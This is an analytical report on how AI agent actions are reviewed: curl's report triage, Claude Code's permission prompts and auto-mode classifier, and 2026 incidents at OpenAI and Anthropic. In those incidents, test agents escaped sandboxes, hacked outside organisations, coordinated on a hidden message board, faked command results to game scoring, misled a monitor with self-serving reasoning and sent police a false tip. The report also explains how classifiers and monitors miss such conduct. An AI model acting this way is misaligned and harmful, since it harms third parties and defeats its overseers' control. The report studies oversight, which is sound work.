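In October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, about twenty times the rate of a year earlier. Since October 26, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public issue tracker, and has kept only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of reports in recent years turned out to be below high severity, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026).

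This policy relies on reporters to judge severity, much as Meta relies on product teams to describe their own risks. But unlike a product team that wants to launch, a reporter has little reason to understate the risk, because a serious flaw earns more credit. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem, so curl can trust a "low" label more than Meta can. He acknowledges that the policy gives attackers more time to use minor flaws before a fix reaches users.

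Handling reports in public doesn't reduce the work per report, but it lets more people share it. By November 21, according to Stenberg's weekly email, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record. Some of them found tasks among the public reports, though Stenberg also credits AI tools with helping newcomers contribute. Their work needs review too, and curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time.

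The curl maintainers also considered dismissing all low-severity reports, as NIST has done with its lowest-priority ones. They decided they couldn't, because the CVE program has an appeals process and another organization would assign a CVE number if they refused. Instead, they have adopted stricter criteria for what counts as a vulnerability.

That new bar affected the results when curl joined a free scanning program run by Anthropic. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the first batch, on November 5, contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities.

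| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong; the suggested fix would have created the flaw | 1 |

Of the scanner's reports, 11% were vulnerabilities and 91% were real problems of some kind. Earlier in the year, about 15% of reports had been real vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of another of Stenberg's posts. curl was using a stricter definition by the time of the scanner's reports, so the lower figure may not mean that the scanner is worse than other reporters. Most of the bugs were ones no user had ever run into, and Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this minor.

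In the week before Stenberg's weekly email of December 5, the curl maintainers received a second batch of 25 findings, all rated low. They already had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish with a release the following Wednesday, so they put off the new batch until afterwards. The delay is safe if the scanner doesn't underrate how serious findings are. The maintainers rated none of the first 45 findings as more serious than the scanner had, but with a sample that small, the scanner could still be underrating up to 6% of findings.

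## Permission prompts in Claude Code and their replacement by a classifier

The curl maintainers can leave a batch of reports until after a release, but an AI agent that asks for permission to run a command usually stops working until somebody answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before it ran almost any command or changed a file. This was universal review, with the user as the only reviewer. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans. In this mode, a second AI model replaces the user as the reviewer of the agent's actions. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page now lists auto mode as the starting mode for most interactive sessions on every plan.

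### How users stopped reading the prompts

A permission prompt shows the user an action to approve or refuse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, which gives the user little information for the decision. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out.

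In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Like doctors who override drug warnings, users who approve most prompts aren't necessarily careless, since most commands are probably harmless.

The steps users took to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5% of these rules allowed every command and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

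*Let the Agent Do It?* reports a survey of 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, they are triaging the prompts themselves, and a 97% approval rate could be compatible with careful review of the few that matter.

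*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not make the action's effect clear. A few involved both.

### Why users reject 39% of plans

Claude Code users refuse 3% of individual requests but 39% of plans. In plan mode, the agent reads the code and writes a proposal, and normally can't edit the source files until the user approves it.

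Users may pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. A plan usually appears once per task, in ordinary language, while the user is thinking about what the agent should do. A request to approve a command may be the eightieth that afternoon and may appear while the user is doing something else.

But plans may also need more correction. A user who refuses one picks "No, keep planning" and tells the agent what to change, so a refusal may mean only that the user wants a smaller change or a different library. A command that lists the files in a folder has much less to correct. The 39% probably includes many revisions unrelated to safety, and the two rejection rates alone don't show how much of the gap comes from attention. A researcher could test this by putting the same dangerous step into a plan in some sessions and into a permission prompt in others, then comparing how often users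 object.

Even reading a plan closely doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a policy with Claude Code. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favored, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

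Both options were reasonable, so the analysts were not wrong to follow the agent, and they might have resisted a bad option. Still, the result suggests that users who dispute a plan's details may accept its main assumptions.

A plan also can't cover what an agent will do when something goes wrong. In one session at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. No sensible plan would have listed that step, so the user could not have refused it when reviewing the plan. When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the first option is to continue in auto mode, where the classifier judges the commands used to carry out the approach the user approved.

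### How auto mode decides

An action in auto mode goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the permission rules that the user or the organization has written. A "deny" rule blocks the action and an "ask" rule sends it to the user. Narrow "allow" rules still work, but auto mode sets aside the broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because otherwise the classifier would never see the most dangerous commands.
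2. Some actions then run without further review. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project folder, where programmers can usually inspect and undo changes with version control.
3. The classifier judges most of the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If that answer is to block, it looks at the action again and reasons before deciding.
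4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, disabling security logs or pushing changes straight into a team's main code. They also cover how to interpret the user's request. According to Anthropic, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who says "clean up my branches" has not authorized the agent to delete a batch of them, since some may belong to colleagues.

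Users can override many of these blocks by asking for the action explicitly, but a few are hard denials. The classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside service, even at the user's request. This is a hard stop for the agent, as the top tier of prescription warnings is for a doctor, but the user can still get around it by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

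Claude Code denies the action if the check fails, for example by timing out, whereas the Shanghai eye hospital issued the prescription when a pharmacist ran out of time.

### What the classifier is shown

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that a file definitely belonged to the user. Without these explanations, the classifier has to compare the action with what the user said.

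Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's actions from the classifier's input, such as the contents of a web page the agent has read, because an attacker may have hidden instructions there. A separate program scans those results for such instructions before the agent reads them. When Anthropic gave the classifier both the explanations and the results, the classifier did worse on a test set of real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. A classifier given only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked things the user had clearly requested.

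If the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, a classifier that can't see earlier results can't tell whether the agent found the right job or guessed. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with a similar checking procedure. Without the earlier results, the models approved 60% of the cancellations that broke the rule, even when the request stated exactly whose jobs the agent could cancel. Showing them the results cut this to 4%. The tests included no hidden instructions aimed at the checker, so they didn't measure the danger of showing it the results.

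For some commands, Claude Code now looks up facts for the classifier, such as whether the destination of an upload is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts don't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with ordinary users, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

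The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

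| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the two checks had failed independently, testers would have refused the same 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 16, but they refused only six. Chance alone would produce a number that low less than 1% of the time, so the misses look correlated, probably because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If a few of them account for most of the 116 misses, the correlation may reflect those few more than dangerous commands in general.

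The correlation made little practical difference in this experiment because the testers caught so few dangerous commands. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, compared with about 953 if the two sets of misses had been independent. Correlation matters more when the human reviewer is good. A reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous commands should find 93 of the classifier's 116 misses if the two fail independently, but could find far fewer if they don't.

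The table also shows a danger in asking people to confirm the classifier's decisions. If Claude Code had turned each of the 937 blocks into an ordinary permission prompt, and the testers had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have let 800 of those commands run. Auto mode mostly avoids this by returning the block to the agent. After three blocks in a row, it asks the user. The user may be more alert by then, but the experiment didn't test that.

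A smaller study found the same weakness. In one part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a model screened the 18 actions of a simulated assistant and sent ten of them to the participant. The ten included all seven actions that went beyond the user's instructions, but participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Participants who answered all 18 prompts approved them 40% of the time. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful here, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Some of the seven actions were also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

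### How far the experiment can be trusted

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, but it may exaggerate the difference in normal use. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It also describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, so they may have been the kind the classifier's rules were written to stop.

The testers had no stake in the code, since a bad command could not delete their work or get them fired. A developer connected to a company's live database has much more reason to read carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

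Each session contained only one dangerous command, so testers had little reason to expect one. That is probably realistic, since most real sessions contain none. It also means the experiment can't show whether people become more alert after spotting a first problem.

Fatigue probably explains at least part of the fall from 17% to 5%. But the testers who had answered 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been those who clicked fastest. Placing the dangerous command at random would not fully solve this problem if fast clickers saw more prompts in the same time. A better test would plant several dangerous commands in each session and compare each person's early and late answers.

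### The missing false-alarm rate

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in the experiment. The rate matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Yang and colleagues found an extreme case of this. When they replaced Claude Code's usual checking model with a stronger one, it missed one of 24 out-of-scope actions instead of ten. But the stronger model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

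The best available false-alarm figures come from tests that Anthropic published in March, which used an older model as the classifier. One test set contained 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. Another contained 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
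| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed 95% of the false alarms but also let through some of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had authorized it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the change's history. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

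At these rates, on a day with 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, the classifier would block 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. Only 17% of its blocks would be correct, but nobody would have to read them, because the agent responds to a false alarm by trying another approach. This is an advantage over a filter that sends its flags to experts. The 17 harmful actions it missed would run without anyone having seen them.

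The number of blocks is weak evidence of whether they are correct. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of just 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block, so false alarms alone could produce roughly the Gusto figure. One engineer there said the classifier's interventions made sense, which is better evidence but comes from only one person.

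### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded any harm from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

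These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an average session. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, about six manual and seven auto-mode sessions per 100,000 would be seriously harmful. Auto mode's apparent advantage would then disappear. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates.

Users also chose their own mode. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who, when working on live systems, leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and will look worse even if the review is better. There could also be a bias against auto mode, because its sessions tend to run longer and so give the agent more chances to do damage.

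In a separate exercise, attacks devised by the outside firm Apollo Research got past the classifier 12% of the time, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

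### Independent tests with ambiguous requests

Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness by giving Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. The goal was clear, but the request left out something important, such as exactly which files the agent could delete.

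Auto mode let through 81% of the overreaching actions. One reason was that 37% of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, the agent often edited a project file to get the same result. But the classifier missed 70% of the overreaching actions it did review, and it blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different.

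Yang and colleagues repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code and two rival agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorized ones (37%), a difference small enough to be chance. It was also inconsistent, blocking 14 and then 8 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions when the researchers submitted them twice more.

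Most of these errors happened because the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The agent was supposed to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke an unstated rule of this kind.

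The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and submitted the same actions again.

| | Out-of-scope actions missed: original request | With the rule stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request | With the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

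When the agents restarted the tasks from scratch with the rule stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts. Adding one sentence to state the rule prevented more out-of-scope actions than using a stronger model did. But each sentence came from the benchmark's answer key, so it was always complete and correct, whereas real users would forget some of the rules.

By Anthropic's own standard, the classifier should have blocked these actions even though nobody had told it the relevant rule, because the agent had chosen the colleague's files on its own and the user had never approved that. A careful human reviewer could have stopped to ask whose files they were. It is unclear whether ordinary users would have done so, and neither study compared the classifier with people on the same tasks.

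### Reviewing high-stakes changes by hand

Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, and its documentation warns against using auto mode to replace review of sensitive operations. But in one experiment, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if people review much better under other conditions, and there is some evidence that they do.

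In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked fine on their own. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name. Only the earlier steps showed that the file contained raw invoice data.

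Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Others, who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, approved 32.5%. The approval rate was 24.2% with a third design, which highlighted the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, although its advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. Approval of safe requests also fell slightly, from 92% with the conventional prompt to 86% with the third design.

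| Study and type of prompt | Reviewers | Harmful requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 14% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
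| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect stated | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 76% |

People did far better in the studies where harmful requests were common and judging them was the whole task. The studies also used different people, requests and definitions of harm, so the table can't show how much each difference contributed. Still, the results are consistent with detection falling when harm is rare and the reviewer is busy with something else.

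Better prompts also take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the one that stated the combined effect. A hundred of the longer prompts would take almost an hour, so this kind of review is practical only for a small share of an agent's actions. Many people already can't read everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read all their agents' output.

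Vorwerck reports a similar division at two of Anthropic's customers, Nuro and Garner Health, where engineers let auto mode handle most of their work but personally check anything the agent would send to another person. An "ask" rule still produces a prompt in auto mode, so a company could require one for every change to its live database and leave the rest to the classifier. Its engineers would then see a few prompts a day, each for an action they already knew to be risky. They would probably catch more than 13.6% of the dangerous actions, but nobody appears to have measured this.

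## Agent incidents at AI laboratories and how long they went unnoticed

Auto mode's classifier checks an agent working for a particular user. AI laboratories also run far larger numbers of agents in training and testing, usually with no user present. In 2026 some of these agents broke into other organizations' computers, and the laboratories took between nine days and about seven months to find out.

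Review can fail because nobody looked, because a check missed the problem, or because a check flagged it and nobody acted. More monitoring helps if nobody looked, but does little if people dismiss the alerts. The table classifies each incident by type of failure, as far as the published accounts allow.

| What the agents did | Date in 2026 | When the laboratory found out | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
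| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, after a security alert | Staff did not act fully on earlier warnings, and no AI monitor covered these tests |
| Claude models broke into three organizations' systems | April onward | July 24, in a search of old transcripts | No live check caught it; unclear whether later sampling included these runs |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems | January | August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators | The July search missed it |
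| Claude sent police a false tip | July 18 | Not given; police learned of it on October 7 | Unknown |

Somebody eventually found all of these incidents, so they can't show how long others have gone unnoticed. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### Two months of warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

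In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Some of their tasks were probably impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, which eventually led them to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

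The first signs of trouble came two months earlier, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report show.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal server | |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed this and the messages |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server | Investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
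| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Opened a security incident and took the server offline |
| July 7–8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Resumed testing |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 19 | Took control of an internal computer cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | | Linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

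On June 27, the responders realized that agents were using the server as a message board, but they let the test continue. OpenAI doesn't say why, though signs of hacking are easy to dismiss during a hacking test. Eight days later, the leaders handling the server failure did not know about the message board, even though two groups of colleagues had seen it. The leaders blocked the route to administrator control that they had found, but the agents soon found another way onto the internet.

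OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Stopping the June test might not have been enough, given how quickly the agents got around the July repairs. It would have helped more if staff had used the pause to find out how the agents were cooperating.

The delay may also have affected the model. Training reinforces behavior that earns a reward, and OpenAI found that serious unauthorized communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs for the main model. Misbehavior that goes unnoticed in training can become more common in every agent that uses the model, whereas a prescribing error that a pharmacist misses usually harms one patient.

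Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face promises in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious alert will now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

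### Monitors that did not cover the tests

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The monitors covered most of the company's internal use of coding agents and many of its largest training runs, but did not run on the tests that led to the break-in. The alert on July 19 came from a general cybersecurity tool that detected unusual activity involving the server's credentials.

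According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized." But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after learning what behavior to look for. It also doesn't estimate how many false alarms the monitor would have raised about agents whose assigned task was to hack something.

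OpenAI now requires this monitoring when models use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior. The requirement covers any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. This closes the gap in coverage, but staff still have to act on the alerts.

### Why reading one agent at a time is not enough

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for METR, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 took part in the attack. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports roughly 17,600 attacking actions over five days, or nearly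 150 an hour.

Some of this activity would look harmless in a single agent's transcript, the record of its actions and reasoning. For example, some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A reviewer who checked only the outcome of such a run might mistake it for an ordinary failure.

Other transcripts were incriminating on their own, because the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A random sample would probably have included some of these agents. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 50 random transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one agent that used the message board. With 50,000 agents, the same chance would have required about 125 transcripts. Such a sample would have revealed the misconduct but not necessarily its scale.

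People could not have read even 50 transcripts in time, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A transcript of two million tokens has about 1.5 million words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to finish it.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. The AI reviewers made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, a reviewer did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

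The reviewers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Using the same model to commit and review misconduct creates a risk of correlated misses. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the reviewers lied, but they aren't confident they would have detected lying.

Transcripts can also be wrong. In about 7% of those examined, agents had faked the results of some commands. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test aimed at the automated scoring system rather than at human reviewers. More careful falsification would have been harder to find.

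Monitoring the shared server would have revealed the pattern with less effort. The server was there to supply software packages, so agents had no legitimate reason to send each other thousands of messages through it. A simple rule could have flagged the unusual traffic without anyone reading the agents' reasoning, though someone would have had to think of the rule in advance.

### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

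OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The company notified those organizations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

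Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had left the internet open, and neither the partner nor Anthropic knew. In the most serious incident for its victims, Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. The package registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, months before Anthropic's review.

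Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews afterward on only a sample of transcripts. It doesn't give the sample size. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so a random 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance of including any of them, and a 1% sample about a 6% chance. Sampling could have exposed the cooperation among OpenAI's agents because so many took part, but it is a poor way to find a few dangerous runs.

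The July search was incomplete too. Anthropic later reported that it had relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts to scan, and that the agent's search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs, which included a fourth incident from January, in August while preparing transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. Reading them at a minute each would have taken people about 153,000 hours. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but Claude did not review any transcripts that the first pass wrongly excluded.

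Since July, Anthropic has added a classifier that monitors internal cybersecurity tests in real time. If an agent tries to escape its sandbox or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that internet access is blocked before each test and to monitor every run.

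### A monitor misled by the agent's reasoning

Anthropic tested whether its newer checks would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. The live classifiers caught them reliably, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three. Separate monitors that read transcripts afterward would have missed the malicious package.

The Claude model that published the package had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Because of this reasoning, the monitor judged that nobody was being harmed. But the model had seen strong evidence that the internet was real. In reruns, it usually kept attacking even when researchers made that evidence clearer, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

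Anthropic's staff had at first made a similar mistake. Their July account described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models, partly because Claude had said it believed the targets were simulated. The later assessment concluded that Claude had been reckless and biased in how it read the evidence, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

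OpenAI's results suggest that reading an agent's reasoning can be very useful when the agent openly acknowledges what it is doing. Anthropic's results show that an agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor when the agent has convinced itself of a convenient belief. Using one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that sees only the actions and their results would be a better safeguard than either alone, provided the second monitor can still tell what the agent is doing.

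### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one of them, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

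Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission. Fortune doesn't report when Anthropic first found it, so we can't tell how much of the delay came before detection and how much came after. We also don't know whether a monitor ever read this transcript. The search of 481 million transcripts may have excluded it, or may have included it and rated it less severe than the break-ins.

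The harm was small because the site's spam filter worked. An agent that submits forms on random websites could easily reach one where a false report sends somebody to an address. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents such submissions without relying on a monitor to notice them, but makes the tests less realistic.

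### How much the monitors read and how quickly people respond

The laboratories' accounts give few of the figures needed to judge their monitoring.

| Activity | What AI monitors read | Alerts reaching people | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal coding agents | A "significant majority" of use before July | About 1,000 conversations in five months | Not given |
| OpenAI's training and tests | Many large training runs before July; now required for capable models that use tools | Not given | Goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes |
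| Anthropic's internal agents | Most use, after the fact | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic's tests | Usually a sample before July; internal cybersecurity tests now have a live classifier | Not given | Blocks the action before it runs, then alerts a person |

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's summary of its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses), or 100 per million, and transferring data without authorization in fewer than 0.0002%, or two per million. These rates cover only what the monitor detected, and the summary doesn't report how much it missed.

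The best public evidence on response time comes from an incident on July 19. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including security keys, and took control of one of the underlying machines.

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. If they had applied this rule to the July 19 alert, they would have paused the tests by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. On June 27, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

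The rule still depends on people judging false alarms correctly, which Anthropic says some of its reviewers failed to do. By spring 2026, its teams were creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide about each environment that the software flagged, and some reviewers dismissed real problems as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. In April, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. It suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents, and is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's responders could also dismiss real problems if most of their pages turn out to be false alarms, and the rule lets a test continue as soon as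 they decide that an alert is false.

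## Which triage designs carry over to AI agents and which fail

Every triage design depends on some condition. For example, OpenAI's new rule for pausing tests depends on responders recognizing a real alarm. A design that works for reviewing people's work may fail for agents because its condition no longer holds. In the table, "inference" marks a verdict based on related evidence because nobody appears to have tested the design on agents directly.

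| Design | Example | Condition it relies on | Verdict for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal review | US hospital pharmacists | Reviewers can read every item attentively | Fails, except for a few actions a day |
| Exemption by category | Auto-verified drug orders | The type of item predicts harm | Works if the categories reflect an action's effects (partly inference) |
| Tiered warnings with hard stops | Shanghai prescriptions | Rules recognize the worst cases, and nobody can get around the block | Hard stops work if they limit access; dismissible warnings fail |
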